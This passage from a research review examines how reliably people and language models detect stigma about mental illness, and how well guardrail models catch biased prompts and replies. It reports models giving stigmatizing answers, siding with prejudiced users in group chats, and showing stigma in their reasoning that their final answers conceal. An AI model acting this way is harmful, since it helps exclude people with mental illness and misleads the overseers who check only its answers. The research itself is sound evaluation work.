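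Those habits could also have shifted over the three months of labelling. One assistant became more alert to implicit discrimination in everyday speech, while the other mostly kept the same views. One of them also began to notice several kinds of stigma in the same answer and worried about reading too much into the answers.

### Three experts and 150 passages

Baes and colleagues report that pairs of annotators agreed on whether a passage contained stigma 66% of the time on average, with an AC1 of .40. These annotators had only two answers to choose from, while the assistants who labelled the interviews had eight.

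The differences between annotators were clearest in the third round of labelling, which introduced the decision rule for hard cases and a new annotator, a doctoral student in psychology. Agreement among the three annotators, measured by AC1, was .22, down from .62 in the previous round. The new annotator marked 66.7% of the 150 passages as stigmatizing, while the two returning annotators marked 30.0% and 24.7%.

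Baes and colleagues attribute the fall to the new annotator. The counts and kappa values below follow from their percentages. A and B are the returning annotators, and C is the new one.

| Pair | Both flagged | Only the first | Only the second | Neither | AC1 | Kappa |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| A and B | 18 | 27 | 19 | 86 | .49 | .23 |
| A and C | 38 | 7 | 62 | 43 | .08 | .19 |
| B and C | 35 | 2 | 65 | 48 | .11 | .24 |

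C agreed with A and B less than they agreed with each other when measured by AC1, but about as much when measured by kappa. Compared with either of them, C flagged nearly all the same passages plus more than 60 others, so C seems mainly to have had a lower threshold for calling something stigma.

A and B flagged similar numbers of passages, but often different ones. Of the 64 passages that at least one of them flagged, both flagged only 18. Their higher AC1 depends largely on the 86 passages that neither flagged. Despite the new rule, they agreed on 69% of passages, compared with 68% in the previous round. The two rounds used different passages, so the rule may have helped, but it clearly didn't resolve the disagreement.

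The annotators discussed every disagreement before fixing the final labels, so no single person's threshold became the standard. The threshold still affects how strict or lenient a model appears. With the plainest prompt, GPT-5.5 flagged 57% of the final collection, which seemed far too much against the agreed labels but might have seemed slightly too little if annotator C had written them all.

### Agreement on the kind of stigma

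Once annotators agreed that a passage contained stigma, they mostly agreed on what kind. AC1 was .82 for its domain (public, self, structural or associative) and .89 for the division into beliefs, emotions and behaviour. But these figures cover only the 19 passages that every annotator called stigmatizing, which were probably among the clearest. Rare labels also make agreement easy. Associative stigma appears in only one passage in the collection, so annotators will nearly always agree that it is absent.

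Annotators had more trouble with stigma mode. After the third round, Baes and colleagues found that many disagreements were about whether a passage expressed stigma or reported it from the perspective of the person who suffers it. They rewrote the rule and gave the annotators a training exercise on such cases.

Meng and colleagues found the same pattern in the interviews. Their two assistants seldom confused one kind of stigma with another, and most of their disagreements were about whether stigma was present at all. As with the models, the chatbot's questions probably helped the assistants tell the kinds apart.

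Leaving out borderline cases can also produce a high agreement figure. In *Analyzing LLM Reasoning to Uncover Mental Health Stigma*, Sankar, Nafar and colleagues (2026) asked two clinical experts to rate stigma in 100 samples of language models' reasoning, from 1 (none) to 5 (overt). They report a weighted kappa of .748, a measure that counts close ratings as partial agreement, but they calculated it on only 49 samples. They had dropped samples with an average rating below 2 and some that appeared only when a model was told to act as a therapist. Many of the dropped samples were probably ones where the experts had to decide whether there was any stigma at all. The experts could also see a severity rating proposed by an automatic tagger, which may have drawn their ratings closer together.

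### Do models fail where people hesitate?

People agree to some extent. In the news and Reddit collection, the models erred about twice as often on passages the annotators found hard as on easy ones. An error on a hard passage is weak evidence against a model, because one of the experts may have given the same answer before the discussion.

Baes and colleagues tried 20 combinations of model and prompt, and at most two of the 20 were wrong on at least half of the easy passages. The average error rate on easy passages was 24%, so there must be others that many combinations got wrong. These mistakes are harder to excuse than mistakes on hard passages, and more guidance about borderline cases may not fix them.

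Baes and colleagues picked the last batch of passages because models disagreed about them. If people also found those passages harder, this selection could have strengthened the link between human difficulty and model error.

### Whose judgement should count?

People's judgments of what is stigmatizing can vary with their own experience. In *Lived Experience Matters*, Giorgi, Bellew and colleagues (2024) asked crowd workers whether about 5,000 Reddit posts stigmatized people who use drugs or alcohol, and also asked about the workers' own experience with substance use. Workers who used substances, or knew someone with a substance use disorder, were more likely to call a post stigmatizing.

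People who used substances and people who didn't differed in which posts they flagged, as well as in how readily they flagged them. Both groups tended to see stigma in the word "addict" and in language that set a group apart, such as "they", but those who used substances were more likely to find discussions of specific drugs stigmatizing. Lowering the threshold of a classifier trained on labels from people who didn't use substances would not reproduce this difference.

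One reason to rely on people with lived experience is their knowledge. Someone who has lost a flat or a job after disclosing a diagnosis may recognise a polite refusal that others would take at face value. Another reason is fairness, because they are the people hurt by the remarks that get missed. Baes and colleagues acknowledge that their labels don't directly include this perspective, and they cite the *Lancet* commission on the importance of including it. Other researchers have already had service users label tweets about schizophrenia and disabled people rate ableist comments.

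But people who flag more posts are not necessarily judging them better. Someone who has often met contempt may detect it where others miss it, or may sometimes see it where it is absent, and Giorgi and colleagues had no independent standard for telling these apart. Self-stigma complicates this further, because someone who believes that their illness makes them a burden may not object when a stranger says so.

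Meng and colleagues give three reasons for using trained annotators instead of crowd workers. Annotators must understand the attribution model, reading stigmatizing text for weeks could harm them, and hard cases need continuing discussion. Training also makes the labels comparable, because "coercive segregation" then means roughly the same thing throughout the collection.

Labels produced this way can be consistent and still be wrong. Geijer and colleagues distinguish reliability, which is consistency, from validity, which requires some outside standard. Meng and colleagues consider it coercive to tell people with mental illness what they "definitely need." Two annotators who share this view will agree, but a person who recovered because a friend urged them to see a doctor might think both were wrong. Geijer and colleagues suggest including raters with different levels of experience, which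 would help here too.

Experts and people with lived experience could reasonably divide the work. Theory can define the difference between blame and fear, but it can't determine how mild an insult can be and still count as stigmatizing. People with lived experience have a stronger claim to decide that, and the experts disagreed about it most.

### One agreed label or every answer?

Both collections on mental illness give each text an agreed label. Discussion can correct careless mistakes, and an agreed label makes it easy to train a classifier and count its errors. But the label doesn't show how much the annotators disagreed. A passage that only annotator C flagged and a passage that nobody flagged could both get the label "no stigma", although a moderator might want to look at the first one.

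Meng and colleagues name this as a limitation and propose releasing each annotator's labels in a later version. Sankar and colleagues kept both ratings for the few samples on which their experts still disagreed after discussion, and used the average. The average preserves some of the uncertainty but doesn't show who objected.

Giorgi and colleagues also gave their model the demographics of the workers who judged the posts. With both demographics and the language of the posts, it reached an AUC of 0.69. They describe this as 17% higher than with language alone, which implies an AUC of about 0.59 for language alone. So the model can make different predictions for the same post depending on who is reading it. An AUC of 0.69 is still modest, which suggests that demographics and wording together leave much of the variation in people's judgements unexplained.

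Keeping every annotator's answer has drawbacks. It requires more annotators for each text, since two people can show only whether they agree. It may also require storing sensitive information about the annotators, such as a diagnosis or a history of drug use. A website deciding whether to hide a post must still choose whose answers to follow, although it can then state that choice openly and change it later.

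### Other cultures and languages

Views of mental illness differ between cultures, but these studies don't test whether people from different cultures would label the same sentence differently. Xu and Hu cite research that links mental illness in Chinese and other East Asian settings to shame, loss of face and damage to the family's reputation. If someone writes, "We told the neighbours my brother was studying abroad," one reader might see a family hiding an illness because of stigma, while another might see ordinary discretion. A reader who shares the family's concern about reputation could be either slower or quicker to recognise this as stigma.

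The existing labels can't show whether people from different backgrounds agree on what is stigmatizing. Of the interview participants who gave their background, 34% were from the United States, 26% from the United Kingdom and 18% from South Africa. The two assistants who labelled their answers were both Asian, in their twenties, and working for a research team in Singapore. No second pair with a different background labelled the same answers. The news and Reddit collection is also in English, and its news articles all come from the United States.

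Translating a collection doesn't solve this problem. Xu and Hu tested models on Chinese versions of the interview answers and checked that the translations kept the original meaning and tone, but the labels still came from the English corpus. Chinese readers might not have marked some of the stigma that the models "missed" in Chinese, and some answers labelled harmless might have offended them.

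## What happens when language models are screened with these tools?

Companies that run chatbots often add a guardrail model that scores each message and reply, and they block any whose score is too high. *DyMT-ESB* (Hida, Kaneko and colleagues, 2026) describes this as a practical supplement to the language model's own safety training. If the guardrail can't recognise politely worded stigma, only that training can keep a politely stigmatizing reply from reaching the user. Researchers have much more thorough measurements of how often language models produce stigmatizing replies than of how many a guardrail stops.

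### Should the landlord renew the lease?

The first large test was IBM's *SocialStigmaQA* (Nagireddy, Chiazor and colleagues, 2023). It used 37 everyday situations that end in a question, such as whether to renew a tenant's lease or whether a family doctor should refuse a new patient. Each situation was combined with each of 93 stigmatized conditions and circumstances, including depression, facial scars and living in a trailer park. Fong and colleagues later used the same list for SDARE-Bench. Each question had a plain wording, one that stressed how suitable the person was, and one in which the asker sounded unsure. With one version of each situation that mentioned no stigma, this made 10,360 questions.

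The models could answer "yes", "no" or "can't tell", and an answer counted as biased if it went against the stigmatized person. Two open models, Flan-T5-XXL and Flan-UL2, gave biased answers 45% to 59% of the time.

Some of this apparent bias was probably a general tendency to answer "no". In one run, Flan-T5 answered "no" to 69% of the questions where "no" was the biased answer, but also to 88% of those where it was the fair one. The published figures imply that "no" is the biased answer to about 62% of the questions, so a program that always answered "no" would look more biased than either model.

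The list of 93 also includes sex offenders and drug dealers, who were among the groups that received the most biased answers. The overall score counts it as bias to advise someone against hiring either a sex offender or a person with depression to help around the house, although the advice may be sensible caution in the first case and is harder to defend in the second.

### Which stigmas attract the most bias?

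Gueorguieva and Caliskan (2026), in *Identifying Features Associated with Bias Against 93 Stigmatized Groups in Language Models*, put these questions to three newer models: Granite 3.0-8B, Llama 3.1-8B and Mistral-7B. They told the models to answer yes or no, without the "can't tell" option. To find out what the most affected groups had in common, they used six features from a 1984 theory of stigma:

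- Aesthetics: how likely the attribute is to provoke disgust.
- Concealability: how easily the person can hide it.
- Course: how long it lasts.
- Disruptiveness: how much it interferes with social contact.
- Origin: whether people think it was present at birth, accidental or deliberate.
- Peril: how dangerous or contagious the person seems.

An earlier study had asked Americans to rate all 93 stigmas on these features, and Gueorguieva and Caliskan had the models rate them too. The models gave more biased answers about groups that people considered dangerous (a correlation of 0.65) and about stigmas that people considered temporary. They also gave more biased answers about stigmas that the models themselves rated as hard to hide. This last result is hard to interpret because the models were bad at judging visibility. For example, they rated using a wheelchair as far easier to hide than people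 did.

The models gave biased answers to 60% of questions about stigmas that people see as threatening, such as a criminal record, and to 11% of questions about traits such as old age. The paper gives no separate figure for mental illness. Since the public considers schizophrenia more dangerous than depression, the higher rate for threatening stigmas suggests that models would treat people with schizophrenia worse than people with depression, but this test can't confirm it.

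### Did the guardrails help?

Gueorguieva and Caliskan then ran all 10,360 questions through the guardrail that each model's developer provides. If a guardrail flagged a question, they assumed that the system would have blocked it, and counted any biased answer to it as unbiased. The last column of the table, calculated from their figures, shows how many biased answers would have remained if a program had blocked the same number of questions at random.

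| Guardrail | Questions flagged | Biased answers before | Biased answers after | After random blocking |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Granite Guardian | 31.9% | 24.6% | 14.2% | 16.8% |
| Mistral's moderation service | 23.5% | 32.9% | 25.1% | 25.2% |
| Llama Guard 3 | 7.6% | 33.5% | 32.1% | 31.0% |

Granite Guardian did better than random blocking, Mistral's service did no better, and Llama Guard did slightly worse. Gueorguieva and Caliskan report that all three reduced the number of biased answers by a statistically significant amount, but this means little because a flag could only lower that number under their method.

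The guardrails also rarely flagged a question for bias. Llama Guard put 44 of the 10,360 questions in its "Hate" category, and Mistral's service put 632 under "Hate and Discrimination". When Gueorguieva and Caliskan set Granite Guardian to detect social bias specifically, it flagged fewer than 1% of the questions, and the share of biased answers hardly changed. The two researchers suspect that the guardrails often react to keywords. Llama Guard, for instance, treated a mention of "having sex for money" as a sign of a sex-related crime.

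However, it's not obvious that a guardrail should flag these questions. A manager who asks whether to hire someone with depression may want a fair answer, and blocking the question would prevent them from getting one. The harm comes from a reply that advises against hiring the person because of the depression. Gueorguieva and Caliskan screened only the questions, so their results don't show whether the guardrails would have caught such replies.

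### Asking a guardrail to look for bias

Since Llama Guard follows a written policy, a developer could tell it to look for stigma. Majumdar, Chen and colleagues (2025) tried something similar in *Evaluating LLMs for Detecting Demographic-Targeted Social Bias*. They gave Llama Guard 3 a written policy on bias against nine kinds of group, including disabled people, and tested it on texts from twelve datasets. It missed 44% of the biased texts and wrongly flagged 18% of the unbiased ones. Adding five relevant examples to the prompt reduced the misses to 36%.

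Its performance depended heavily on the kind of bias. With ten examples, its F1 was 0.90 on a collection of hate speech and 0.84 on ToxiGen, but only 0.36 and 0.17 on two collections of stereotypes. Stigma about mental illness often takes the form of a stereotype, so the two low scores are probably the better guide to how well it would detect that stigma, though Majumdar and colleagues don't report results for mental illness separately.

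Llama 3.1-8B, a general-purpose model of the same size, missed only 11% of the biased texts when given no examples, but wrongly flagged 69% of the unbiased ones. The best of the smaller models that Majumdar and colleagues trained for the task missed 5% and wrongly flagged 23%. Those models were trained on other texts from the same twelve datasets, so they may do much worse on new material, as the classifiers trained on interviews about Avery did. Still, the comparison suggests that giving an abuse detector a written policy doesn't make it good at detecting bias.

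A newer version, Llama Guard 4, also did poorly on logic puzzles designed to reveal stereotypes. *Evaluating Implicit Biases in LLM Reasoning through Logic Grid Puzzles* (2025) reports that Llama Guard 4 screened the puzzles together with language models' solutions and flagged at most two puzzles in any version of the test. All the flagged puzzles involved health conditions, and it labelled them as defamation, a category meant for false claims about real people.

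Hida and colleagues had one language model hold conversations with six others about stereotypes, including stereotypes about disability, without stating the stereotypes openly. They then screened both the questions and the replies with Google's ShieldGemma and treated a conversation as over once it flagged anything. ShieldGemma stopped many conversations from an older test with more provocative scripts but fewer of these milder ones, and biased replies remained among those it let through. This is the most direct evidence here that a guardrail can let biased replies pass, but it concerns disability in general and five other categories.

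Longer conversations also gave the models more chances to produce a biased reply. For each model, the first biased reply came between the sixth and tenth turns in 8% to 11% of conversations. A test that stops after one question would miss these.

### When the user is already prejudiced

SocialStigmaQA mostly asks for advice without taking a side, but the stigmatizing items in SDARE-Bench already contain a prejudice, and the test is whether the model goes along with it. Fong and colleagues collected eight models' replies to both the group chats and the single messages, then used their classifier, trained on 1,392 expert-labelled replies, to detect stigma in both sets.

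| Measure | Single messages | Group chats |
|---|---|---|
| Replies with stigma | 31% | 69% |
| Replies that actively pushed back | 15% | 5% |

These averages include the matched items without stigma. The models almost never introduced stigma when replying to those items (14 replies across all eight models), so the rates for stigmatizing items must be higher. In ordinary group chats that contained stigma, 80% of replies expressed or accepted it. The figure rose to 97.5% when the researchers replaced the target and the defender with two more people who supported the stigmatizer.

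The models seem to have focused on being helpful. Each group chat ends with a request for advice or help with wording. Suppose four neighbours want a friendly note telling a man with schizophrenia that he shouldn't come to the street party. A model that writes the note helps exclude him, however kind the wording. To avoid this, the model would have to question the request, which is harder than avoiding offensive words.

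On SocialStigmaQA, Fong and colleagues found stigma in only 2.4% of answers. They suggest that fixed answer choices may hide stigma that open-ended replies reveal. This is plausible, but the gap between 2.4% and 31% doesn't measure the effect, because the tests differ in several other ways. A model can avoid bias on SocialStigmaQA by answering "can't tell", and the asker usually hasn't expressed a prejudice for the model to agree with.

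The SocialStigmaQA score also depends heavily on how researchers run the test. Gueorguieva and Caliskan ran it without the "can't tell" option and found biased answers 25% to 33% of the time. Both teams tested a version of Mistral-7B, which scored 33% in Gueorguieva and Caliskan's test. If Fong and colleagues' 2.4% is an average over all eight of their models, Mistral-7B can't have scored above 19% in their test. A fair comparison would test the same models on the same situations in both formats.

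The difference between single messages and group chats is hard to explain for similar reasons. The chats are longer, have more speakers and contain more signs of stigma, and Fong and colleagues acknowledge that they did not separate these effects. Their figures combine all 93 stigmas, with no separate rate for mental illness. They ran their five harmful-content detectors on the messages and chats but not on the models' replies, so we don't know how many of the stigmatizing replies an output filter would have stopped.

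### Would a model work closely with John?

The best-known test of language models for stigma about mental illness is by Moore, Grabb and colleagues (2025), in *Expressing stigma and inappropriate responses prevents LLMs from safely replacing mental health providers*. They gave five models vignettes from an American survey, each describing a person with depression, schizophrenia, alcohol dependence or ordinary daily troubles. They asked whether the model would work closely with, live next door to, befriend or socialize with the person, or accept them marrying into the family, and how likely the person was to be violent towards others. The models had instructions to follow good therapeutic practice, which included not stigmatizing anyone.

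GPT-4o gave stigmatizing answers 38% of the time and Llama 3.1-405B 75% of the time. No model gave a stigmatizing answer about the person with daily troubles, so a general tendency to avoid claiming friends or neighbours can't explain the results. All but the smallest model showed significantly more stigma towards alcohol dependence and schizophrenia than towards depression. Every model always rejected the person with alcohol dependence as a relative by marriage. Larger models weren't reliably better, since Llama 3.1-405B did worse than the 70B version.

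The meaning of the answers is less clear. A language model has no family, so an unwilling answer is at most a sign of the associations the model has learned. Moore and colleagues acknowledge that survey answers may not match how a model behaves elsewhere. All five models are also old now.

Sankar and colleagues extended this test in 2026 by examining how models reasoned before they answered. They work for BetterHelp, which sells therapy and funded the study. The company has a commercial interest in whether people see chatbots as a substitute for therapists, although the researchers have released their data and code for others to check.

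They tested eight models and added vignettes for bipolar disorder, borderline personality disorder, eating disorders and psychosis. Another language model, Claude Opus 4.5, marked stigmatizing passages in the models' reasoning. For all eight models, it found stigma in the reasoning more often than the multiple-choice answers revealed. One model answered that it would let a woman with depression marry into the family because her condition was "treatable", which implies that an untreatable condition would be a reason to refuse.

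Telling a model to act as a therapist usually made its final answers less stigmatizing but its reasoning more so. Asking it to reason before answering also reduced stigma in the final answers. A developer who checked only the answers could conclude that either instruction had removed the stigma.

The gap between reasoning and answers comes partly from Sankar and colleagues' broad definition of stigma. One of their categories is treating normal behaviour as a symptom. They gave a moderate severity score to the remark that a man "shows signs of an eating disorder", although they had written the vignette to represent eating disorders. This category dominated the results for eating disorders and bipolar disorder. When they counted only passages of at least moderate severity, the gap remained for most models but largely disappeared for the Llama models. A paragraph of reasoning also has more room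 for a stigmatizing remark than a single-letter answer does.

Opus 4.5 was both the judge and one of the eight models tested, and it received far fewer marks than the others for the daily-troubles vignettes. Its responses may have been more restrained, or its marking may have favoured reasoning like its own. Clinicians checked the marks it gave on 100 examples and mostly agreed with them.

The reasoning contained no clear examples of two familiar beliefs, that people with mental illness never recover and that their illness is a moral failing. Yet beliefs about moral or character flaws were among the most common in the news and Reddit passages that Baes and colleagues labelled. A filter designed around what people write could therefore check model output for the wrong things, such as blame, when the model is more likely to recommend caution.

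### A doctor's choice of verb

Stigmatizing language can also affect a model's decisions without appearing in its reply. Huang, Zhou and colleagues (2026), in *Artificial Intolerance*, wrote neutral clinical notes about invented patients, then added phrases that cast doubt on the patients, blamed them or maligned them. For example, "still has 10/10 pain" became "is insisting that his pain is 'still a 10.'" Test results and vital signs stayed the same. Nine models, including GPT-5.4 and Claude Sonnet 4.6, then chose between treatments.

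All nine models tended to choose less intensive care after reading the stigmatizing notes. A single stigmatizing phrase produced a significant change, and more phrases produced larger ones. Phrases expressing doubt about symptoms had the greatest effect on treatment. Letting the models reason for longer reduced the effect but did not remove it, and having them first rewrite the note in neutral language worked less well.

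Some of the changed decisions may have been reasonable, because a few pairs differ in more than tone. A patient who "frequently overuses oxycodone" seems to be at greater risk from opioids than one who "sometimes requires more oxycodone than prescribed". The pain example is more convincing, since both versions give the same pain score.

The notes covered sickle cell disease, obesity, cirrhosis and fibromyalgia. Huang and colleagues acknowledge that they did not test psychiatric disorders. Their study shows that professional wording can change a model's decisions, but not that it does so for patients with schizophrenia or depression. They also argue that such wording easily evades guardrails, but they ran no guardrails on the notes.

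### From a reply to a person

None of these experiments followed people using a chatbot for their own purposes. Researchers haven't established how often chatbots give stigmatizing replies about mental illness in real conversations, or how many of these replies current guardrails stop. They also haven't shown that reading such a reply makes someone more ashamed or less likely to seek treatment.

Moore and colleagues cite a survey of American adults with a diagnosed mental health condition who had used language models. Almost half had used the models for mental health support. More than half of those found it helpful, while 9% reported dismissive, incorrect, offensive or similar statements. The survey doesn't separate stigma from ordinary mistakes, and people may not notice stigma in a sympathetic reply, especially if they already believe the stereotype.

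A survey of users would also miss people harmed by advice given to someone else. The models in SDARE-Bench usually sided with stigmatisers, so if a landlord asks a chatbot about an applicant's history of depression, it may recommend choosing another tenant. The landlord may be satisfied with the answer, and the applicant will never see it.
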